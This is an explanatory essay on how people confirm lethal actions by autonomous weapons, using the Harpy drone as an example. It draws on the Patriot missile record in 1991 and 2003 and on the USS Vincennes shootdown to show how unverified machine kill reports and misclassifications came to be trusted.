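# Human confirmation of lethal actions by autonomous weapons, and why unverified machine reports come to be trusted

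## What a person can confirm about a weapon that acts by itself

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US military has defined the term in nearly these words since 2012 (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles or hunt radars. Diplomats have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014, and much of that discussion concerns what a person must know and be able to do to count as controlling the weapon.

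The Israeli drone Harpy shows why a person may be unable to confirm an autonomous weapon's target before launch. A crew launches it from a canister on land or on a ship. It then flies over an area, searches for emissions from air-defence radars, and dives into a radar when it finds one. *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), a sales brochure from its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". IAI says elsewhere that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* says it can search for 2.5 hours and cover more than 300 miles, compared with about 4.5 minutes and 55 miles for HARM, a homing missile for the same kind of target. Palladyne AI, which advertises the drone, gives missions of up to nine hours, though the two figures may refer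 to different versions. By either figure, the crew may have launched the weapon hours before it strikes. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, says more generally that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when or where.

Suppose a crew launches one Harpy at dusk, to clear a corridor for aircraft due at midnight. The crew and its commander might want to confirm four things:

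1. Authorisation, before the launch: that the attack they are about to permit is one they want and may lawfully make.
2. Intervention, while the weapon flies: that it is behaving as expected, and that they can stop it if it is not.
3. Kill confirmation, after the strike: that it destroyed the radar, and not something else.
4. Deactivation, at the end: that a weapon which found nothing can no longer attack.

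Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. For example, a crew can launch a weapon with great care and never learn what it hit.

### The four checks

An officer who authorises a Harpy launch is approving a set of conditions, since nobody yet knows which radar will switch on. The officer needs to know what is likely to be transmitting in that area during those hours, and what the drone's seeker can and cannot tell apart. Wood (2026, *Ethics and Information Technology*) discusses a comparable anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but perhaps not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A careful user therefore keeps it away from farmland, or launches it at night, when farmers have stopped work but tanks are still out.

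The time a person has to confirm an attack varies enormously. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) contrasts a planned strike on a fixed target, which lawyers, staff and commanders examine in advance, with the situation of a fighter pilot, who may have only seconds. Software may also be reducing the time other commanders have. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports on one such product. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a hearing in Washington that September, where critics warned that AI targeting could become too fast for the people who have to authenticate it.

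If the data link fails after launch, the approval still stands, but it rests on what the officer knew at the time, which can quickly go out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade launching a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The US definitions don't make clear whether the commander approved an attack on each tank separately, wherever it is now hiding. A Harpy flight lasts much longer than twenty minutes, so the officer's information could be even more out of date.

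Intervention requires more of the equipment. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) writes that the operator must be able to observe the system's status, predict how it will behave, and influence it. The operator also has to understand the scene around the weapon. Human-factors researchers divide this understanding into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Stopping an attack depends on the last of these, because an operator who waits until the mistake happens is too late.

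The time between the first sign of an attack and its impact can be too short for a person to respond. Horowitz and Scharre count at least thirty countries that have automatic defences against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft for this reason. A person sets the rules, turns the system on and can turn it off, but does not approve each shot. Attention can also lapse during long, quiet watches. Puscas writes that supervisors cannot stay attentive constantly, and that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely they are to notice a failure and take over in time. Researchers call this the automation conundrum.

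An operator who loses the communications link to a weapon can no longer intervene, and what the weapon does next depends on its design. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a target the operator had already selected, according to Just Security. An older edition of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy allowed roughly this for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, but prohibited them from selecting new targets after losing communications. The Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as autonomous, can reportedly find and attack targets on its own where jamming blocks radio control. Harpy's crew has no means of intervening, so a lost link would not reduce their control.

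After the Harpy dives, the radar goes quiet. This could mean that the strike destroyed it, or that its crew saw the drone coming and switched it off. The weapon can provide no further evidence because it was destroyed in the strike. To confirm the result, someone needs a picture or signal from another source, such as a satellite, a second drone or intercepted radio traffic, that shows both what the object was and that it burned. Such evidence is an independent check because it comes from outside the system that produced the result. Without one, people have little protection against a false report, which is a machine's statement that something happened when it did not, whatever the cause.

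The next decision, in this case the midnight flight, sets the deadline for checking what the weapon hit, rather than the weapon itself. If an attacking drone carries a camera, a broken link may cut off the last moments of video, which would have shown what it hit. Other sensors can still show this if someone has pointed them at the right place.

Armed forces estimate what an attack did through a procedure called battle damage assessment, which includes kill confirmation. Analysts assess physical damage (did the antenna break?), function (can the radar still operate?) and the wider system (can the area's air defences manage without it?). Their conclusions are estimates because the evidence can be incomplete. For example, a photograph of a scorched vehicle may let them answer the first question but not the other two.

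The last check concerns a Harpy that never found a radar. Somebody should know that it is harmless before friendly radars start up nearby or anyone on the ground picks it up. A weapon can lose the ability to attack by command, by timer or by running out of power. A command needs a two-way link, to send the order and to return confirmation that the weapon obeyed. Without that link, only the timer and the loss of power remain, and the person has to infer the weapon's state from how much time has passed. Wood says of a weapon set to switch itself off after an hour that "we may assume it will do so", absent some mechanical malfunction. That assumption is usually reasonable, but the check is needed to catch a malfunction, and a person can't detect one from the elapsed time. There may be plenty of time to inspect the weapon, if anyone knows where it came down.

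### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of decisions. In Wood's definitions, a human in the loop takes a direct part in the system's decisions, while a human on the loop can override the system at any time, though it needs no input to carry out its mission. When humans are out of the loop, or off it, nobody can guide or override the system after deployment. Harpy is in this last category. The Pentagon instead uses the term "semi-autonomous" for weapons that may attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. According to Just Security, these roughly match the in-the-loop category, and what the Pentagon calls "operator-supervised autonomous" weapons come closest to the on-the-loop category.

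The same hardware can move between these categories. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each engagement. Just Security concludes that users reportedly run what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. A change of policy could reverse that without any change to the drone. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

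A decision-support system differs from all of these because it is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. Puscas likewise says that a system is not autonomous as such if it detects and classifies a target by machine learning and then presents it to an operator who chooses whether to attack. The distinction matters for responsibility, since an identifiable person has approved the strike, but it may matter much less for what that person knows. An officer who sees a recommended target without any of the evidence behind it can approve or refuse the strike but can hardly check the recommendation.

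Terms such as "in the loop" also describe a person's role only up to the attack. A person can be in the loop when a missile is launched and still have no way to find out where it landed.

### Meaningful human control

The standard that human confirmation is supposed to meet is best known as *meaningful human control*, a term from *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal controls over weapons. The paper was responding to the British government, whose ministers had promised that the operation of weapons would always remain under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, however, called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking anyone, and held that this could be entirely legal. Article 36 argued that somebody always sets some of a mission's parameters, so a promise of human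 control does not by itself rule anything out. It therefore demanded meaningful human control over individual attacks, which has three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcomes.

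UNIDIR observed in 2014 that people had soon begun to drop the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase, so it could refer to whole weapon systems or only to their critical functions of selecting and attacking targets.

Horowitz and Scharre approached the definition from the other end, by asking what control people have over the weapons they already use. Imagine someone in a room who presses a button every time a light bulb goes on, and a weapon that fires at every press. A human has fired the weapon, but the control is far from meaningful. A pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers. The pilot, though, sets their output against other knowledge of the weapon and the situation, and judges whether to fire. From cases like these the two writers derive three components:

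- People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its users have the training to control it.

Horowitz and Scharre decline to add a duty to be able to call off an attack, which the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, had proposed in 2014. They reply that nobody could recall a thrown rock, and that such a rule would outlaw whole classes of weapons that everyone accepts. Their point is fair for a rock, which is in the air for a second or two, but a Harpy flies for hours, and a good deal can change on the ground in that time.

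All three components are present or absent by launch. They concern the decision to launch, and only the third, which covers design and training, extends to switching the weapon off. None requires anyone to find out what the weapon hit. Article 36 comes closer because it wants people to answer for outcomes, which they cannot do properly unless someone has established what happened. But the information it asks for is a forecast of the weapon's effects.

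A more common complaint is that the phrase "meaningful human control" is vague. Wood objects that the standard works supporting it often do not specify what it would look like in practice, and that some versions amount to bans. Requiring direct control over every individual attack, for instance, would rule out anti-missile systems that few people object to. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, finds that some people take the phrase to mean a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises part of the control by writing targeting code years earlier. He also thinks the phrase is too passive, because a user can satisfy it by having a kill switch and never using it.

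The two critics want opposite remedies. Wood would base control on limits that people set beforehand on time, area and type of target. He argues that within such limits, even a weapon that nobody can recall extends its user's will, as a thermostat does for the person who set it. Holland Michel would replace "meaningful" with "mindful" and require a user who is present and attentive. One of his examples is an interface that requires the user to confirm through other sources that no civilians are near the target before approving an attack.

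The four checks make either remedy testable. For each check on a given weapon, an investigator can establish what the person could see, how long they had, and whether any of the evidence came from outside the weapon. A Harpy crew can authorise an area, a period and a class of target, but it cannot intervene, and it needs someone else's sensor to confirm a kill. Wood would probably call that control if the crew had chosen the area well, and Article 36 would not. The checks cannot settle this disagreement, but they show that it is mainly about whether approving a class of targets in advance can replace judgement about each attack.

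One weakness in the case for advance limits is that they are only as good as the user's knowledge of how the weapon behaves. If a user knows that an anti-tank weapon confuses tanks with bulldozers, it is because someone checked what the weapon had selected. If nobody makes that check after real attacks, each new authorisation relies on what testers saw on the range.

### Trusting a report that one cannot check

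Where no independent check exists, a person has to decide how far to believe the machine. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. One form is acting on wrong advice, as the commander of the midnight flight might by sending the aircraft solely because a screen lists the radar as gone, even though such screens are often wrong. The other is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when the screen shows no other radars and nobody looks for any.

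Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement. A commander who has lost an aircraft to a false report may afterwards ignore the screen and trust a pilot's glance out of the cockpit, even if the pilots are wrong more often. Puscas describes a similar pair of errors, over-trust and under-trust, in which confidence in a system exceeds or falls short of what the system can do. Experimenters have produced both errors in the laboratory. They are harder to see in the field, because a commander can learn whether the screen deserved more or less trust only by comparing its reports with what happened on the ground.

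## Patriot missiles in 1991: counting kills from the system's own reports

During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot air-defence batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel fired at about 44 Iraqi ballistic missiles. American officials said at the time that the batteries had shot down almost all of them. A year and a half after the war, Congress's auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about four cases. Much of the difference arose because the batteries' computers reported kills but could not detect whether the target had survived, and few people checked those reports on the ground.

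The count of 44 comes from Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues' *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999), a review by six physicists that began as an American Physical Society project. The count could be off by about two because the exact number was still classified.

### What the console registered

A Patriot battery had a radar, a control station and eight launchers, each with four interceptors. The radar tracked the incoming missile while a computer steered the interceptor up the missile's path, so that the two met nearly head-on. At the end of the flight, a small radar in the interceptor searched for the target and set off the warhead, which scattered about 900 pellets of 50 grams each. The system could also launch automatically. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a study for the Congressional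 Research Service, lists automatic launches at false targets among the system's wartime problems.

The interceptor had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres of the incoming warhead to have a good chance of destroying it. The two missiles approached each other at roughly 3 kilometres per second, so a timing error of three thousandths of a second could move the explosion by nine metres. The interceptor's pellets also spread out quickly after the explosion. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992) quotes testimony by the MIT physicist Theodore Postol that a miss of 30 metres was nine times less likely to damage the target than a miss of 10 metres.

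Iraqi engineers had modified the Soviet Scud to give it more range, lengthening the fuel tanks and cutting the warhead from about 1,000 kilograms to 300. The modified missile tended to break up as it re-entered the atmosphere, so a Patriot battery faced a warhead followed by a stream of debris. According to the House committee, at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots launched in the war were fired at debris or false targets.

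When an interceptor's signals stopped at the moment the computer expected it to explode, a "fusing symbol" appeared on the operator's panel and the system recorded a probable kill. But Sullivan and colleagues point out that the symbol did not show that the interceptor was near its target, or even that its radar had picked up the Scud's warhead. Patriot's chief engineer told the auditors that the system would record a kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the required distance, where a kill was very unlikely or impossible. If Postol's rule holds, the chance of damage at six times the required distance is 1/36 of the chance at the required distance.

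The explosion in the sky was poor evidence of a kill too, because an interceptor that found no target blew itself up after a set delay. Crews and television audiences saw a flash either way.

A Patriot could hit a Scud and still leave the warhead intact, for instance if its pellets tore open a fuel tank. The Los Angeles Times (1992) pointed out that a surviving warhead can devastate whatever it lands on, even if a Patriot has blown up the missile. The Army therefore used two categories of success. In a "warhead kill", the Patriot exploded, burned or disabled the warhead. In a "mission kill", it diverted the Scud, and the defended area suffered no significant damage.

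Better records might have shown which of these had happened. Most batteries ran without data recorders, apparently for fear that the recorders would cause malfunctions. Operators could print the tracking data, but only by pressing a button during the attack. Hildreth found printouts for only about a fifth of the warhead kills the Army claimed, and added that such data could not prove a kill on their own.

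### How the success rate fell

At a briefing in Riyadh in the first week of the war, a spokesman announced that Patriots had shot down nine out of ten Scuds and that the tenth had landed in the sea. One reporter had just come from a crater ten feet deep, beside a building with its back blown out and pieces of missile all around. The spokesman, who had received no reports of damage, promised to look into it. A Saudi officer later suggested that a falling Patriot might have made the crater. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, at one point put Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and President Bush put it at 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*

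After the war the Army lowered its success figure in stages. The first three rows below show the Army's overall success rates, as Sullivan and colleagues give them. The other two count only warhead kills backed by better evidence. The last row comes from *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a review by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

| Date | Share of engaged Scuds | What the figure counted |
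|---|---|---|
| March 1991 | 96% | Successes, according to the Army |
| May 1991 | 69% | Successes, according to the Army |
| April 1992 | 59% | Successes after a second Army study: 22 warhead kills and 4 mission kills |
| April 1992 | 25% | Warhead kills in which the Army had high confidence |
| September 1992 | 9% | Warhead kills for which GAO found strong evidence |

Before the second study, the Army had claimed a success rate of about 70 percent, based mainly on two documents. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis 1992), GAO's April testimony, found that neither document supported the claim. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled from telephone calls to keep its air-defence school informed of events. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more Scud warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The other was a draft report on ground damage. A single engineer had spent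 24 days in Saudi Arabia and covered about a third of the engagements there, and by the time he reached a site, people had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. One photograph in the report supposedly showed a warhead that Patriot had disabled, but the object was a fuel tank.

The damage report also counted a warhead as destroyed by Patriot unless someone found damage on the ground, even though some units had not looked for any. This is reasonable in a city, where people would notice a large explosion, but much less so in a desert. Hildreth found that about a fifth of the warheads claimed as kills might have come down in open or sparsely populated country.

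According to the House Committee on Government Operations, some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged broke up in flight and landed with warheads that failed to explode or only partly burned. When a Patriot had fired at a Scud that did this, the Army could cite the same behaviour as evidence of a kill.

For its second study, the Army dropped the spreadsheet and gathered more records. It now claimed high confidence in about 11 warhead kills, a quarter of the engagements. Patriot's deputy project manager told GAO that "high confidence" meant only that the Army was more confident about these cases than about others, not that it was sure.

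GAO accepted the evidence as strong for about four of the 11. This evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, and radar data showing a Scud slowing sharply, with debris in the air, after the interceptor exploded. For the other seven, the Army had only the Patriot system's own computer data, indicating that it had detected, engaged and intercepted a Scud, and reports of no damage on the ground.

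Four out of 44 is 9 percent. GAO's summary at one point calls this a share of launches, but the arithmetic fits engagements. The figure does not measure how often Patriot succeeded, because a warhead destroyed over the desert might have left no strong evidence. Some of the four are also doubtful. Hildreth told Congress that the Army's data from 1991 would support a claim of only one warhead kill.

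Israel had checked the reports much sooner. On the first day Patriots operated there, the batteries reported hits on Scuds that went on to explode on the ground. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, told the House committee that the reported hits showed only that the Patriot warheads had gone off when and where intended. Israel's wartime defence minister and chief of staff later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over the country.

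Israeli data also revealed a software error that made Patriot's tracking less accurate the longer a battery ran. Israel gave the US Army evidence of this two weeks before the error contributed to a Scud destroying a barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia. A battery there had been running for more than 100 hours and, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), searched for the incoming Scud in the wrong place.

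### The television tapes

News crews had filmed many of the engagements, often from hotel roofs, and their tapes offered an independent check. The Army did not use the tapes to score engagements, but Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis did. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993), they found many misses, a few hits that left the warhead working, and no clear case of a destroyed warhead.

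Lewis and Postol's method uses the distance J that a Scud travels between two frames of video, which is about 70 metres at an altitude of 10 to 12 kilometres. In the first frame that shows a Patriot's explosion, they measured the distance D between the Scud and the centre of the fireball. The Patriot had exploded at some unknown moment since the previous frame, and the Scud could have moved at most J in that time, so the two were at least D − J apart at the explosion. Lewis and Postol counted a clear miss only when D was at least 3J, which means a gap of at least 2J, or about 140 metres for a Scud at that height filmed from the side. Other camera angles make distances look shorter than they are, so the measured gap is still a minimum.

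If the fireball covered the Scud, they did not estimate the distance. Instead, they followed the Scud down where possible and looked for a flash when it hit the ground.

Lewis and Postol found that 24 of the 32 interception attempts they could measure were clear misses. After adding tapes that showed only part of an engagement, they examined 29 engagements, at least 27 of them certainly distinct. They counted 28 as failures and could not score the other because the Scud might have landed outside the defended area. Perhaps the most debatable failure involved a Scud whose appearance changed after the explosion and whose warhead then landed as a dud. The Army credited Patriot with disabling it. Lewis and Postol thought it unlikely that a pellet had reached the fusing mechanism, which was behind the warhead, without setting off the explosive on the way.

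GAO, which had been very critical of the Army's evidence, also rejected the tapes. In GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), experts said that the cameras were too slow, that a single camera could not show depth, and that broadcasters might have spliced footage from different engagements. GAO did not conduct its own technical review of the tapes.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington think tank, argued that a successful interception would look like a miss on television, because the Scud would have moved past the fireball by the next frame. This effect is real, but it can explain a gap of at most the distance a Scud travels between frames, and the clear misses were at least three times that. No gaps fell between those two distances. Critics also pointed out that the fireballs on the tapes looked 50 to 400 metres wide, while a photograph from a daytime test showed a burst of about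 ten metres. Nobody has fully explained the difference, but it matters little for the clear misses because their distances do not depend on the fireball's true size.

A more serious question is whether the bright object on the tapes was the warhead. Lewis and Postol checked by timing its fall. From about 11 kilometres up, a warhead should reach the ground in around 10 seconds, and an empty fuel tank in 25 to 50. The objects they timed took about 12 seconds on average. Most of the six physicists found this convincing, but one, O'Dean Judd, recorded reservations about the identification. Burning fuel, rather than an exploding warhead, might also have caused the flashes on the ground. But in the main group, the known dud produced no flash, while all nine other Scuds that the cameras followed to the ground did.

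Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, thought ground damage was better evidence than video. He said that if dozens of Scuds had come down in populated areas without catastrophic damage, something must have been stopping them. Postol had compared the damage in Israel before and after Patriots arrived and found it was greater afterwards, though the difference was not statistically significant.

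Engineers at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, objected in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* that Lewis and Postol's criteria for success virtually guaranteed a finding of failure. The objection has some merit for engagements where the tape ends early. But the review by Sullivan and colleagues, to which the engineers were responding, had already tried a stricter count that kept only the cases with a ground flash or extensive damage. That left 19 failures, one more than the Army's final figures allow for the whole war. If two of the 19 were Scuds that Patriot had diverted, the count would fall below the Army's 18. But Patriot would then have had to succeed in all but one of the other 25 engagements to match the Army's total, which is hard to believe.

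The actual number of kills is still unknown. Lewis and Postol did not score 15 to 17 of the engagements, so even if all their scores are right, Patriot could in principle have succeeded in up to 39 percent of engagements. In 1999 the Army's verdicts on individual Scuds were still classified, so outsiders could not compare them with Lewis and Postol's scores case by case. The American Physical Society had offered in 1994 to study the tapes and the classified data together, but the Defense Department declined, saying another review would add little.

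Sullivan and colleagues also criticised the choice of assessors. Patriot's own programme office had run both Army studies with technical support from Raytheon, and both organisations had a large stake in the result.

### An invented example of false reports

To see how such reports affect a success rate, suppose that an air-defence system hits its target in 700 of 1,000 engagements. It reports a kill in 95 percent of the hits and 60 percent of the misses.

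| | Hits | Misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill reported | 665 | 180 | 845 |
| No kill reported | 35 | 120 | 155 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

An operator who has only the reports sees a success rate of 84.5 percent, when the true rate is 70 percent. Of the 845 reported kills, 180 (about 21 percent) are false.

The reported kill rate also changes little with the system's actual performance. If *h* is the true share of hits, the share of reported kills is 0.95*h* + 0.60(1 − *h*), or 0.60 + 0.35*h*. A system that never hit anything would still report 600 kills in 1,000 engagements. If the true hit rate fell from 70 percent to 35, the reported rate would fall only from 84.5 percent to about 72.

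Suppose that someone independently checks one reported kill in ten, chosen at random. Among about 85 checks, they should find about 18 false reports. The number would usually fall between 11 and 25, which is precise enough to show that the display is badly wrong. The choice has to be random because inspectors who visit only the sites that are easy to reach, as may happen in a war, can get a misleading sample. They would also need to check some of the 155 engagements without a reported kill to detect the hits that the system missed, of which there are 35.

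### When a check seems worth its cost

Checking takes people, aircraft or time, so an operator has to decide whether it is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that a report is false, *L* the loss from acting on a false report, and *C* the value of the resources a check uses. If the check is reliable and comes early enough to prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. The loss might come from a commander moving troops under a defence that does not work, which is the danger the House committee saw in the inflated Patriot figures.

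Trusting a false report loses 100 and checking loses 5, so checking is worthwhile when the chance of a false report is above 5 percent. In the invented example the chance is about 21 percent, so trusting a report loses about 21 on average, and the operator should check. But an operator who believes that 2 percent of reports are false expects to lose only 2 by trusting one, and skips the check. Only a check could reveal the true rate, so the belief stays at 2 percent and the operator skips the next check too.

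The operator mistakenly values each check only for the report it tests, although it also provides information about all later reports. Checking the sample of 85 would cost about 425, while acting on all 180 false reports would cost 18,000. If the operator's belief were right, the sample would contain one or two false reports, so finding 18 would be strong evidence against it. An organisation can therefore avoid the problem by requiring a small random sample of checks even when everyone trusts the system. It can also make checking easier, for example by using a second drone to film the strike, as Ukrainian units now do.

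This argument does not apply to every operator. Some people distrust a new machine by default, and an operator who starts out believing that 10 percent of reports are false will check them and soon learn the true rate. Distrust does not help if the operator ignores the reports, because that teaches them nothing and wastes the correct ones. Checking is also harder in some places than in others. Israel could inspect impact sites in its own cities within hours, while American units in Saudi Arabia had to search a desert under restrictions from their hosts. Some false reports also cause harm before anyone can check them, as when Patriot crews shot down allied aircraft in 2003 after the system had misclassified them.

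An operator can also have good reason to trust an unchecked report if earlier tests measured how often the system is wrong. Someone who knew the rates of 95 and 60 percent in the invented example could work back from the 84.5 percent on the display to the true 70. The tests have to resemble the conditions of use, though. According to Hildreth, the Army reported complete success in Patriot's engineering tests against missiles before the war, so Patriot crews had some reason for confidence. But the Iraqi Scuds came down in pieces, and they flew at 2.0 to 2.2 kilometres per second, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 for the Soviet missiles Patriot was designed to stop.

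## Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988: trusting and distrusting the display

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The batteries' computers had misclassified the aircraft as incoming missiles, and nobody corrected the error in time. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Each crew had at most a few minutes to confirm its target.

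### Aircraft that looked like missiles

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew then used IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio system that sends a coded signal which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. According to the inquiry, quoted in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), they had about one minute to decide.

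The board found several causes besides the crew's decision. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered such weapons worldwide, although Iraq could have had only a few of them. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The crew had trained for generic threats but not for false alarms.

The crew also couldn't check the display against the wider picture of the airspace that other units had, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board thought a crew with this picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working.

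Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot took the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, though nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. According to Breaking Defense, the Army had by then introduced new safety measures intended to put people firmly in control. Ding traces the shootdown to "ghost tracks". When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could interfere and create a false ballistic missile track. A neighbouring Patriot radar would therefore have been a poor check on the display.

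The crews also had to pick out a few enemy missiles among a far larger number of friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* cites figures from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. In the first 30 days of combat, there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in the war, two of which hit allied aircraft.

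The two friendly aircraft were about one in 20,000 of the 41,000 sorties flown, but they were 18 percent of Patriot's 11 launches. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a system can be right about almost every aircraft and still be wrong about a large share of the targets it fires at. The figure of one in 20,000 also understates Patriot's error rate, because many of the sorties may never have come near a battery. Pilots complained that Patriot radars locked on to them so often that they feared flying in the airspace the batteries covered.

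### How crews learned to trust the system

In 2005, the Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance and concluded that its IFF had worked poorly. Training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that the board also faulted the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

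John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, tried to explain why operators had exercised so little control. Researchers at his laboratory began by asking whether the crews had been disciplined and alert enough, and called this work the Patriot Vigilance Project. They ended up studying 20 years of the system's history and warned against blaming the crews too much.

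Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares criticised training that consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Operational tests had shown that Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but according to Ding, the Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in training.

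In semi-automatic mode, Patriot selects a target and a person has to approve the shot. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, a person approved firing on a track that the system had misidentified. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He placed such systems in a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and automation reliable enough to work alone.

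Kahn and colleagues give Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War as one reason crews trusted it. If they are right, that trust was based partly on kills nobody had confirmed.

Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because the problems with IFF left them little time or information to overrule the system. The objection is strong in the Tornado case, where a sceptical operator would have seen the same missile symbol and no IFF reply, with a minute to decide and no wider air picture. Training in false alarms might have prompted the operator to look harder at the track's speed and position, but it could not have supplied the missing communications. The Defense Science Board's call for more human control has the same limitation, because an operator with more authority still needs some evidence other than the classification on the screen.

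### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. It carried Aegis, which combines radars, computers and missiles to defend ships against air attack. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes.

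The airliner was under suspicion from the start, because American forces in the Gulf were instructed to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Early in the flight, a sailor's IFF console briefly registered a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not sending this code. The sailor had aimed the console at the area around the airport, and it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre disputed the F-14 report.

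The ship sent repeated radio warnings and got no reply. Its captain, Will Rogers, had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles if the aircraft ignored the warnings, but he decided to wait. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, a sailor who coordinated information on air tracks began to report that it was descending, though his own console would have shown it climbing. He was afraid that the gunboats were distracting the commanders from the aircraft, so he repeated the report whenever there was a gap on the ship's internal voice circuit, and towards the end he was reportedly yelling.

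The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have read the altitude from the console in front of him. He passed on the report of a descent without looking, and later testified of the people who had made it, "I had no reason to doubt them". Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing, and killed everyone on board.

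The report that the aircraft was descending may not have determined Captain Rogers's decision to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it bore directly on the decision and may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked the ship. Both endorsed Rogers's decision. By Crowe's account, Rogers had less than five minutes to act after learning of the possible threat, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

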